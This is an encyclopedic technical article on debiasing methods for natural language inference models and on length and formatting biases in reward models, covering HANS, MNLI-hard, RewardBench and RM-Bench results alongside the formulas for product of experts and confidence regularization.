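# Accuracy costs and narrow gains of debiasing, in language inference models and reward models

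## Language inference, its shortcuts, and how reward models are tested

In machine learning, debiasing means training or adjusting a model so that it stops relying on a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the right label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Around 2018 to 2020, researchers studied the problem closely in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their debiased models often lost some accuracy on ordinary test data and improved mainly on test sets built around the shortcut. Reward models, which score candidate answers when developers train chatbots, similarly tend to favor long and heavily formatted text. Developers now correct for this, and whether those corrections also lower accuracy depends partly on what the test sets in the two fields measure.

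### The inference task and MNLI

An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and assigns the pair one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral covers everything else. For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails that there are at least three people on the dock. It contradicts the claim that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. The claim that she sells them to provide for her family is neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise.

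The standard training set is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), which contains 433,000 sentence pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They drew premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone conversations, government documents and travel guides. Crowdworkers read each premise and wrote three hypotheses for it: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. For the development and test examples, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority label became the official one. Individual labels matched the official label 88.7% of the time.

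Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set contains held-out examples from those five, so it has the same distribution as the training data. The "mismatched" set covers the other five genres, which differ in topic and register, but crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses in the same way, so it preserves most of the habits that give rise to shortcuts. BERT-base, a pretrained language model that was the usual baseline in this research, scores 84.6% on the matched set and 83.3% on the mismatched one, according to *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), which treats both sets as in-distribution.

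### Word overlap and HANS

When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label in MNLI is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. Even the 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could fit those by keeping the overlap rule and adding a crude rule for negation.

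To find out whether models had learned the rule, McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set, a test set on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. They called it HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), and it covers three versions of the shortcut, each a special case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
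- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken string of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

For each version of the shortcut, they wrote five bias-aligned sentence templates, on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and five bias-conflicting ones, on which it gives a wrong answer. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all, so HANS is split evenly between the two kinds. They chose the vocabulary to make every sentence plausible, so that a model wouldn't reject a hypothesis merely because it sounds odd.

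HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether its sentence pairs are neutral or contradictory. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which would make the pair neutral, but the wording suggests that the actor didn't, which would make it a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring label from the usual three and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities before choosing a label made little difference.

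They tested four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN works from a parse tree, and BERT was then the state of the art. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. The HANS scores are in the order lexical overlap, subsequence, constituent.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, entailment correct | HANS, non-entailment correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
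| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

Guessing would give 50% in every HANS column. The models answered "entailment" almost every time, as they would if they relied on the shortcut. BERT had some success with particular constructions, such as sentences with a conjunction (39%), but scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. People also found the sentences harder than average, with crowdworkers scoring 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on the two halves (75% and 77%), so the shortcut doesn't explain their mistakes.

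Much of the later literature reports the overall HANS average, which doesn't show this split. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%. Utama and colleagues report 61.1% for plain BERT-base, while the BERT figures in the table average about 55%. A debiased model can raise the average while losing accuracy on the entailment half, a loss visible only in the separate scores.

### Hypothesis-only cues and MNLI-hard

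The other important shortcut uses the hypothesis without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 53.9% accuracy on MNLI's matched test set, where always guessing the most common label gives 35.4%. It still reached 52.3% on the mismatched set, so the cues in the hypotheses carry over to genres absent from the training data.

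The cues come from how people write when they must produce sentences quickly. The easiest way to contradict a premise is to negate it, so words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. To write an entailed sentence, workers made the premise vaguer, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral one, they added a purpose or a cause. Length was also a cue in SNLI, an older corpus built from image captions, where neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short. No single cue word is very frequent, so this shortcut is more diffuse than word overlap and harder to list in full.

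Text written by language models has the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's evaluation set and 88% on one that GPT-4 generated.

Gururangan and colleagues used their classifier, which sees only the hypothesis, to divide the test sets. The examples it labelled correctly became the Easy subset, and those it got wrong became the Hard subset, usually called MNLI-hard. The best of the three models they tested scored 77.0% on the full matched set, 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard. BERT later narrowed the gap. Utama and colleagues report that BERT-base scored 76.8% on the matched part of MNLI-hard, about eight points below its score on the full matched set.

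MNLI-hard is a much milder test than HANS. It consists of ordinary MNLI examples, selected after the fact by one weak classifier, whereas HANS consists of artificial sentences from thirty templates. Selecting examples can also create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing contradictions that contain "no" leaves a set in which "no" mostly signals one of the other two labels. A model could therefore score higher on such a subset by reversing how it uses the cue, without getting better at inference.

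### Reward models and the length shortcut

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, a person or another model has marked one response as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). Developers use the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to select the best of several candidate answers.

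Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the odds of a preference. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))), which rewards any lead for the chosen response. The loss is the same whether that lead comes from correctness or from length.

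The usual measure of a reward model's quality is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score. It doesn't count how much higher that score is, and random guessing gives 50%.

Reward models can use response length as a shortcut, much as NLI models use word overlap. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three preference datasets: human judgments of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on Stack Exchange, and synthetic dialogue preferences (RLCD). In all three, choosing the longer response was only slightly better than chance at picking the preferred one. Yet the scores of reward models trained on these datasets correlated strongly with length, at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Newer reward models show weaker but still clear correlations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27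 for two 8-billion-parameter models on a public benchmark. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) counts bold text, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks among the shortcuts of reward models. It also includes overlap between prompt and response, citing HANS as the precedent.

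Unlike word overlap in HANS, length is partly a shortcut and partly evidence of quality. The correct label in HANS follows from the meaning of the sentences, and overlap cannot change it. But a longer answer may be better because it contains more, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, and an annotator who chose it may have had good reason. This makes it harder to say how an unbiased reward model should treat length.

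### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Researchers usually compare reward models on preference benchmarks, which are fixed sets of responses where the better answer is known. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first to be widely used. Its core is about 3,000 pairs in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Many Chat pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and leading reward models scored above 95% on them. Chat Hard includes adversarial pairs in which the rejected response reads well but answers a slightly different question. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat, 57.2% on Chat Hard, and 31.3% on one of the adversarial subsets.

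*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test, with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that they appeared in models' training data. In five of the domains, the reward model must rank one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The Ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on whether the reward model rates every right answer above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

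Models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original. The top model in mid-2025, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% and scored 66.3% on precise instruction following. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of 16 candidate answers on other tasks. The average score predicted results after reinforcement learning much less reliably.

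Neither benchmark holds style constant, so an overall score on either doesn't show whether a model judges content well or just favours the style of good answers.

### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to separate the two. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so the reward model cannot rely on recognising which response came from a stronger model. In the chat domain, the incorrect response is a copy of the correct one with factual errors inserted. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a correct one-sentence answer got a reward of 4.48, and the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" got 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead over the correct answer amounts to a 54% probability that the wrong answer is better.

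Liu and colleagues then produced every response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one popular reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, in the chat domain.

| Correct response | Against concise wrong response | Against detailed wrong response | Against detailed wrong response with Markdown |
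|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Detailed | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal cells, where both responses have the same style. Easy accuracy averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response is more elaborate, and Hard accuracy averages the three cells above it, where the wrong response is more elaborate. This model scores about 93% on Easy, 72% on Normal and 19% on Hard. It can often tell right from wrong when style is equal, but it usually prefers a more elaborate wrong response to a plainer correct one, which is similar to the HANS result.

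Across all four domains (chat, mathematics, code and safety), the effect was weaker but still general. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the best overall average, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where guessing would give 50%. Thirteen of the top twenty models scored below 50% on Hard. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct did better on Hard (69.4%) than on Easy (57.5%), so a high Hard score may reflect a preference for plain, short answers. The problem has continued beyond the models of 2024. Shinoda and colleagues tested INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which led RewardBench in December 2025, and it scored 92.8% on Easy but only 52.4% on Hard.

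### Matched preference data and public benchmarks

NLI studies use matched test data to measure how much debiasing lowers accuracy. For a reward model, the equivalent is a held-out split of its preference training data. Singhal and colleagues report that their uncorrected models reach 61.5% accuracy on such splits for WebGPT, 70% for Stack Exchange and 80% for RLCD. These figures look low beside benchmark scores, but annotators often disagree, which limits how high they can go. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on some older preference test sets at 60 to 70% for that reason.

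Whether a public benchmark of preference pairs matches a reward model's training data depends on the model. RewardBench has an extra section, Prior Sets, made of test sets from four older preference collections. UltraRM-13b had trained on the training splits of several of these collections, so much of the section came from the same sources as its training data. The section was a transfer test for the Starling models, which had not trained on those splits. Popular newer training sets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar had no public test split, so developers used whatever benchmarks existed.

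Benchmarks also differ in how often the preferred response is the longer one. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), short responses are noticeably more common among the rejected ones, so a bias towards length helps a reward model score well. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), which tests answers based on retrieved documents, reports no significant length difference between chosen and rejected responses. In RM-Bench, the correct response is the more elaborate one as often as it is the plainer one.

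The effect of a length correction on overall accuracy depends on how often the better response is the longer one. Among pairs of unequal length, let w be the share in which the better response is longer. If the correction lowers accuracy on these pairs by c points and raises it by g points on the rest, overall accuracy changes by (1 − w)g − wc. With c = 2 and g = 6, the same correction raises accuracy by 1.2 points on a benchmark with w = 0.6 and lowers it by 0.4 points on one with w = 0.8.

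Shinoda and colleagues split RewardBench by length and found that the uncorrected FsfairX model scored 95.1% where the better response was longer and 77.9% where it was shorter. A higher or lower benchmark score after debiasing therefore does not show whether the model has become less accurate on its own preference distribution.

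## Accuracy lost on matched data and gained on challenge sets

In 2020, Utama and colleagues compared three debiasing methods on BERT-base: product of experts, learned-mixin, and their own, confidence regularization. Targeting word overlap raised average accuracy on the HANS challenge set by four to eight points and lowered accuracy on matched MNLI data by at most 1.6 points. But matched accuracy fell by five points when learned-mixin targeted hypothesis-only cues, and on a paraphrase task all three methods made the model noticeably worse at recognising ordinary paraphrases.

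### The bias-only model

All three methods begin with a bias-only model, a weak classifier that uses only the shortcut features. For word overlap, Utama and colleagues gave it hand-built features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For hypothesis-only cues, they gave it only the hypothesis. If the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, the shortcut alone is probably enough to solve the example, and a model trained on that example may learn only the shortcut.

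In the formulas below, p is the main model's probability distribution over the three labels, b is the bias-only model's distribution, and y is the correct label. The bias weight β = b_y is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label.

The simplest way to use β is to give bias-aligned examples less weight. Ordinary training minimises −log p_y, while example reweighting minimises −(1 − β) log p_y, so an example with β = 0.95 gets a twentieth of its normal weight. The three methods are more elaborate versions of this idea, and all of them discard the bias-only model after training.

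### Product of experts

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed this method at about the same time as two other groups. During training, they multiply the two models' probabilities label by label and rescale the results to sum to one:

p′ = softmax(log p + log b), or p′_k = p_k b_k / Σ_j p_j b_j.

The loss is −log p′_y, and training changes only the main model. This is meant to make the main model learn what the bias-only model cannot predict.

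The effect appears in the gradient on the main model's logit (its raw score before the softmax) for the correct label. This gradient has size 1 − p′_y. If the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3, ordinary training produces a gradient of 1 − 1/3 = 0.667 on every example. When this untrained model is combined with a bias-only model that gives the correct label 0.95, the product also gives it 0.95, and the gradient shrinks to 0.05. If the shortcut misleads the bias-only model and it gives the correct label only 0.05, the gradient grows to 0.95. The gradient is therefore 19 times as large on the bias-conflicting example as on the bias-aligned one.

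He et al. work out the gradient in two extreme cases. When the bias-only model assigns probability 1 to the correct label, the gradient is zero, so the main model learns nothing from the example. When the bias-only model assigns equal probability to every label, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

The method lets the main model get bias-aligned examples wrong. Suppose the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 and each of the other two labels 0.4, while the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.95. The normalized product of their probabilities still gives the correct label about 0.90, so the training loss is low. At test time, the main model is used without the bias-only model and answers this example incorrectly.

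### Learned-mixin

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer introduced this variant in 2019. It adds a weight that sets how much the bias-only model counts for each example:

p′ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b).

The main model computes a non-negative g(x) from its representation of the example. Setting g = 1 gives the plain product of experts, and g = 0 gives ordinary training. In the example above, where the main model is uniform and the bias-only model gives the right label 0.95, the gradient is 0.05 at g = 1, about 0.25 at g = 0.5, and 0.667 at g = 0.

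Training could make g zero everywhere, which would undo the debiasing. To prevent this, the loss includes a penalty that grows as the weighted bias-only probabilities become flatter. Challenge sets such as HANS have no development set for tuning the strength of this penalty. Utama and colleagues kept the default value, so learned-mixin may be able to do better than their results show.

### Confidence regularization

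Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularization to keep bias-aligned examples useful. They first train a teacher, an ordinary BERT-base model, and record its probabilities p̂ for each training example. They then soften those probabilities according to the bias weight:

S_j = p̂_j^(1−β) / Σ_k p̂_k^(1−β).

Finally, they train a new model of the same design to reproduce the softened probabilities S_j, with the loss −Σ_j S_j log p_j. When β is near 0, the teacher's output is nearly unchanged. As β approaches 1, the softened probabilities become equal across labels.

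If the teacher outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), with the correct label first, and the bias weight is 0.8, the exponent is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Raising the three probabilities to that power gives 0.979, 0.549 and 0.549, and dividing by their sum gives a target of about (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). With a bias weight of 0.1, the target would be about (0.87, 0.06, 0.06).

The correct label keeps the highest target probability in both cases, so a main model that matches its targets still gets the bias-aligned example right, but with less confidence. Product of experts barely penalises a wrong answer on such an example. Training on these targets involves no penalty strength to tune, but it requires a second full training run for the teacher.

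### Results on MNLI

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The development and HANS figures are averages over five training runs. Each test figure comes from a single run because the MNLI test server limits submissions.

| Method | Targeted bias | MNLI matched, dev | MNLI matched, test | HANS average | MNLI-hard, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | none | 84.3 | 84.6 | 61.1 | 76.8 |
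| Product of experts | word overlap | 82.8 | 83.0 | 69.2 | – |
| Learned-mixin | word overlap | 84.0 | 84.3 | 64.9 | – |
| Confidence regularization | word overlap | 84.3 | 84.7 | 69.1 | – |
| Product of experts | hypothesis only | 83.5 | 82.8 | – | 79.8 |
| Learned-mixin | hypothesis only | 80.5 | 79.5 | – | 79.2 |
| Confidence regularization | hypothesis only | 84.6 | 84.1 | – | 78.3 |

Against word-overlap bias, confidence regularization did as well as product of experts on HANS and lost no accuracy on MNLI, as its designers intended. Product of experts lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Learned-mixin kept most of its accuracy on matched data but gained less than half as much on HANS as the other two methods.

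The results are less clear for hypothesis-only cues. Confidence regularization again lost the least accuracy on the test set, but it gained only 1.5 points on MNLI-hard, half the gain of product of experts. Learned-mixin lost 5.1 points on the test set, more than twice the 2.4 points it gained on the hard subset.

The gains on HANS were uneven too. Product of experts and confidence regularization each raised accuracy by 9 to 14 points on the subsequence and constituent categories, but by less than one point on lexical overlap. Both methods still did poorly on the bias-conflicting half. On its subsequence examples, product of experts scored 36.0% and confidence regularization 43.0%, up from 5.6% for plain BERT but still below chance.

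Part of confidence regularization's gain on HANS came from self-distillation, an ordinary training technique that doesn't target the shortcut. Utama and colleagues tested this by training a model on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities, without a bias-only model. The model trained this way scored 64.4% on HANS and 84.6% on MNLI. Self-distillation therefore accounts for 3.3 of the 8 points gained by confidence regularization, and it does about as well on HANS as learned-mixin.

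### How the bias-only model affects the cost

He et al. tested product of experts with three bias-only models: a BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis, a model that used the words of both sentences without their order (a bag of words), and a model that used hand-built features covering word overlap, negation and differences in length. The table gives matched MNLI accuracy in per cent for BERT and two older models, ESIM and DA.

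| Bias-only model | Its own accuracy | BERT | ESIM | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 84.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 |
| Hypothesis only | 52.5 | 84.3 | 75.0 | 68.6 |
| Bag of words | 66.1 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 56.3 |
| Hand-built features | 65.4 | 81.7 | 68.9 | 58.8 |

Debiasing lowered accuracy more when it used either of the two bias-only models that scored higher on MNLI by themselves. BERT lost at most 2.8 points, while DA, which ignores word order and so has little to learn from beyond what a bag of words captures, lost up to 16.

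He and colleagues also tried a cruder method, deleting every training example that the bias-only model could solve and training on the rest. BERT's matched accuracy fell to 65.5% with the hypothesis-only model and to 51.7% with the hand-built features. In the second case, BERT overcorrected, and its HANS scores were close to those of a model that always answers "non-entailment", the reverse of the original fault.

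Product of experts had a milder effect, but it still lost accuracy on the bias-aligned half of HANS. He and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine how many examples of a label a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that label. Each HANS category contains equal numbers of the two labels, so the accuracy on each half can be calculated from the two F1 scores. For BERT with the hand-built features, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 92% on the entailment half and rose from about 4% to about 45% on the non-entailment half. The F1 score for entailment rose too, because the model wrongly predicted entailment less often. He and colleagues describe little degradation on entailment, which is true of the F1 scores but not of the accuracy.

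Their comparison isn't perfectly even. The debiased BERT converged slowly, so they trained it for eight passes over the data instead of four.

### Fact verification and paraphrases

Utama and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other tasks. FEVER is a fact verification dataset in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. The claim's wording alone often indicates the answer. For example, "did not" usually goes with "refutes". The challenge set, Fever-Symmetric, has two versions and contains claims on which those cues can mislead a model.

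Plain BERT scored 85.8% on the FEVER development set and 57.9% and 64.4% on the two challenge versions. Product of experts lost 2.5 points on the development set and gained 3.8 and 1.1 on the challenge versions. Learned-mixin lost 2.7 points and gained 2.5 and 0.5. Confidence regularization, which uses a teacher model, gained 0.6 points on the development set and 2.6 and 1.8 on the challenge versions. An existing reweighting method without a teacher model, which weights examples by how strongly phrases in the claim predict the label, matched or beat all three on the challenge versions, gaining 3.8 and 2.1 points, and lost only 0.3 on the development set.

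The trade-off was much sharper in paraphrase detection. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) asks whether two questions are duplicates, and pairs that share many words usually are duplicates. The challenge set, PAWS, has pairs with nearly the same words, often in a different order, but most are not duplicates. The table gives accuracy in per cent on each class.

| Method | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
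|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Plain BERT labelled almost every PAWS pair a duplicate. Learned-mixin and product of experts raised accuracy on non-duplicates from 9.8% to about 50%, while accuracy on duplicates fell from 96.9% to about 70%. The debiased models separated the two classes better than a coin flip, which would score 50% on both, but much of the change was a general shift towards answering "not a duplicate".

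Confidence regularization lost less accuracy on PAWS duplicates than learned-mixin and product of experts did, but it also gained less on non-duplicates. It gained about 1.7 points on non-duplicates for each point lost on duplicates, close to the other two methods' gain of about 1.5. It lost 3.4 points on QQP's own duplicates, so it did not preserve accuracy there as it had on MNLI.

### Where the lost accuracy goes

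Utama and colleagues trained a product-of-experts model on MNLI to ignore word overlap and found that most of its loss in matched accuracy came from bias-aligned examples, which the bias-only model could already solve. When they used the product of the main and bias-only models' predictions at test time, instead of the main model's alone, matched accuracy returned to the level of plain BERT and the gain on HANS disappeared.

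The main model had not learned to handle some bias-aligned examples by itself, because the bias-only model had handled them during training. Recombining the two models could restore the accuracy lost on MNLI, but it would also bring back the wrong answers on HANS.

They also attribute confidence regularization's accuracy loss on QQP to how many training examples the bias-only model can solve. It solves almost 80% of them from word overlap, where guessing would solve 50%. It is right with a confidence above 0.8 on 53% of all examples, compared with only 12% for the same kind of model on MNLI.

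With bias weights that high, the softened targets carry little information. QQP has two labels, so a teacher output of (0.95, 0.05) with a bias weight of 0.9 becomes about (0.57, 0.43). When half the training set has targets like this, the model gets only weak guidance about which pairs are duplicates. Confidence regularization therefore works best when the shortcut solves a modest share of the data and enough other examples remain.

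To check this, Utama and colleagues added up to 2,500 PAWS examples to the QQP training data and tested on about 10,000 others. Plain BERT's accuracy slowly rose on non-duplicates and fell on duplicates. Product of experts made both changes larger, reaching 93% on non-duplicates with a large loss of accuracy on duplicates. Confidence regularization benefited most from the new examples, reaching 77.05% overall with all 2,500, compared with 71.63% for plain BERT.

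### Debiasing without naming the shortcut

The methods so far depend on someone having identified the shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, removed that requirement with a different bias-only model, a copy of BERT trained for three passes over 2,000 MNLI examples. A model with so little training picks up surface patterns first, so a shortcut can probably solve the examples that it solves confidently.

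With the new bias-only model, product of experts worked about as well on HANS but lost more accuracy on MNLI. Plain BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI and 61.5% on HANS. Product of experts scored 82.9% and 67.9% with word-overlap features, and 80.7% and 68.5% with the new bias-only model, so its loss on MNLI grew from 1.6 to 3.8 points. The new bias-only model detects several shortcuts at once, so it reduces the weight of more training examples. Confidence regularization again lost the least, scoring 83.9% on MNLI and 67.7% on HANS.

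Utama and colleagues gradually weakened the debiasing during training to recover some of the lost accuracy. They raised the bias-only probabilities to a power that fell from 1 to 0.8, which flattened them and made bias-aligned examples count for more. With product of experts, this recovered 1.2 points on MNLI but lost 1.7 on HANS. The same change improved accuracy on both when applied to example reweighting.

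In a test of the same adjustment on QQP and PAWS, using example reweighting, the PAWS score declined as the final value of the power was lowered. At a final value of zero, debiasing faded out altogether and the model performed like plain BERT. The model could still relearn the shortcut late in training, once the bias-aligned examples regained their full weight.

### How much HANS scores vary by chance

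A HANS score from a single training run is not very informative. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. The HANS rows cover only bias-conflicting examples.

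| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |

The last row covers one of the five constructions within lexical overlap. In an example of this construction, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". One model got none of these examples right, while another got two thirds right. Their MNLI scores didn't reveal this difference, since all 100 models scored within 1.2 points of each other. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions can fit MNLI equally well, and that chance decides which one a model reaches in training.

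Bias-conflicting lexical overlap examples make up a sixth of HANS. Raising accuracy on these examples alone from the worst model's level to the best model's would raise the HANS average by more than eight points, about as much as product of experts does. Comparing one lucky debiased run with one unlucky baseline run could therefore show a large gain even if the debiasing method had no effect.

The gains in Utama and colleagues' first comparison are more reliable, because they averaged five runs and reported the spread. Product of experts and confidence regularization each gained about 8 points on HANS, and the spreads imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 0.7 points for those gains. Learned-mixin gained 3.8 points with a standard error of about 1.2, so the size of its gain is much less certain. The MNLI scores vary so little that even the 1.5-point loss from product of experts on the development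 set is clearly real.

Because baselines also differ between studies, a method's gain over the baseline in the same study is more informative than its absolute score.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers report larger gains on HANS and smaller losses on matched data. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained BERT-base five times with each of ten debiasing methods, including their own, InterpoLL. The table gives some of their results in per cent.

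| Method | MNLI matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.9 | 62.4 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7 | 71.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 84.4 | 72.3 |
| GroupDRO | 84.3 | 72.5 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 |

Deep feature reweighting retrains only the final layer, on data balanced between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss.

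InterpoLL works on the model's internal representations. A small auxiliary model first sorts the training set, and the examples that it gets wrong count as bias-conflicting. Whenever the main model trains on a bias-aligned example, InterpoLL blends in the representation of a bias-conflicting example with the same label:

z = (1 − λ) f(x_aligned) + λ f(x_conflicting), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5.

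The original example always keeps at least half the weight, and the label stays correct because both examples share it. The model still trains on every bias-aligned example, but the mixing dilutes the shortcut features. The method gained 13.2 points on HANS. It lost 0.3 points on MNLI, which is about the size of the standard error and so could be chance.

Korakakis and colleagues tested ten debiasing methods on MNLI, FEVER and QQP, and in all 30 cases the debiased model still scored below plain BERT on matched data. Many of the differences are small, and because the methods share one baseline per task, a baseline that scored high by chance could explain some of the pattern. Confidence regularization lost 1.3 points on FEVER, where its designers had reported a gain of 0.6 in 2020.

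*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to find the shortcuts. The model proposes surface patterns in MNLI as short pieces of code, and statistical tests select those that predict a label. Another language model then edits each selected pattern out of some examples to test whether the trained classifier's predictions change. The procedure rediscovered word overlap and negation, though neither was specified in advance.

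The confirmed patterns then served as input to several debiasing methods. Product of experts raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8%, and a version that also rebalances groups of examples reached 65.0%. Both stayed within 1.2 points of plain BERT on MNLI. These averages cover only three runs, with standard deviations above four points. The debiased models also scored only slightly above the 62.4% on HANS that Korakakis and colleagues report for BERT without debiasing.

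LEACE, which erases the directions in a model's representations that encode the shortcut, lost about 15 points on MNLI. Deep feature reweighting of the final layer lost 3.4 points and brought no compensating gain on HANS, although Korakakis and colleagues had found that it was effective and lost little accuracy. How much accuracy a method loses evidently depends on how researchers define the groups and set up the training, so one favourable result isn't enough to show that it loses none.

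Stronger pretrained models need less correction. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT of similar size, scored 74.5% on HANS without debiasing, and product of experts added only 3.5 points. Korakakis and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight larger models, where InterpoLL added between 4.4 and 6.6 points, at most half the gain for BERT-base. T5-3B, for example, rose from 78.9% to 84.5%.

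Newer models do better still. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used a sample of 300 HANS examples to test classifiers built on recent language models. Every model with at least three billion parameters scored between 89% and 94%. Two models with under a billion parameters classified most of the lexical overlap and subsequence examples correctly, but scored only 16% to 21% on bias-conflicting constituent examples. More than half of the sample tests the constituent shortcut, so these scores can't be compared directly with full HANS averages. But they suggest that word overlap is now mainly a problem for small models.

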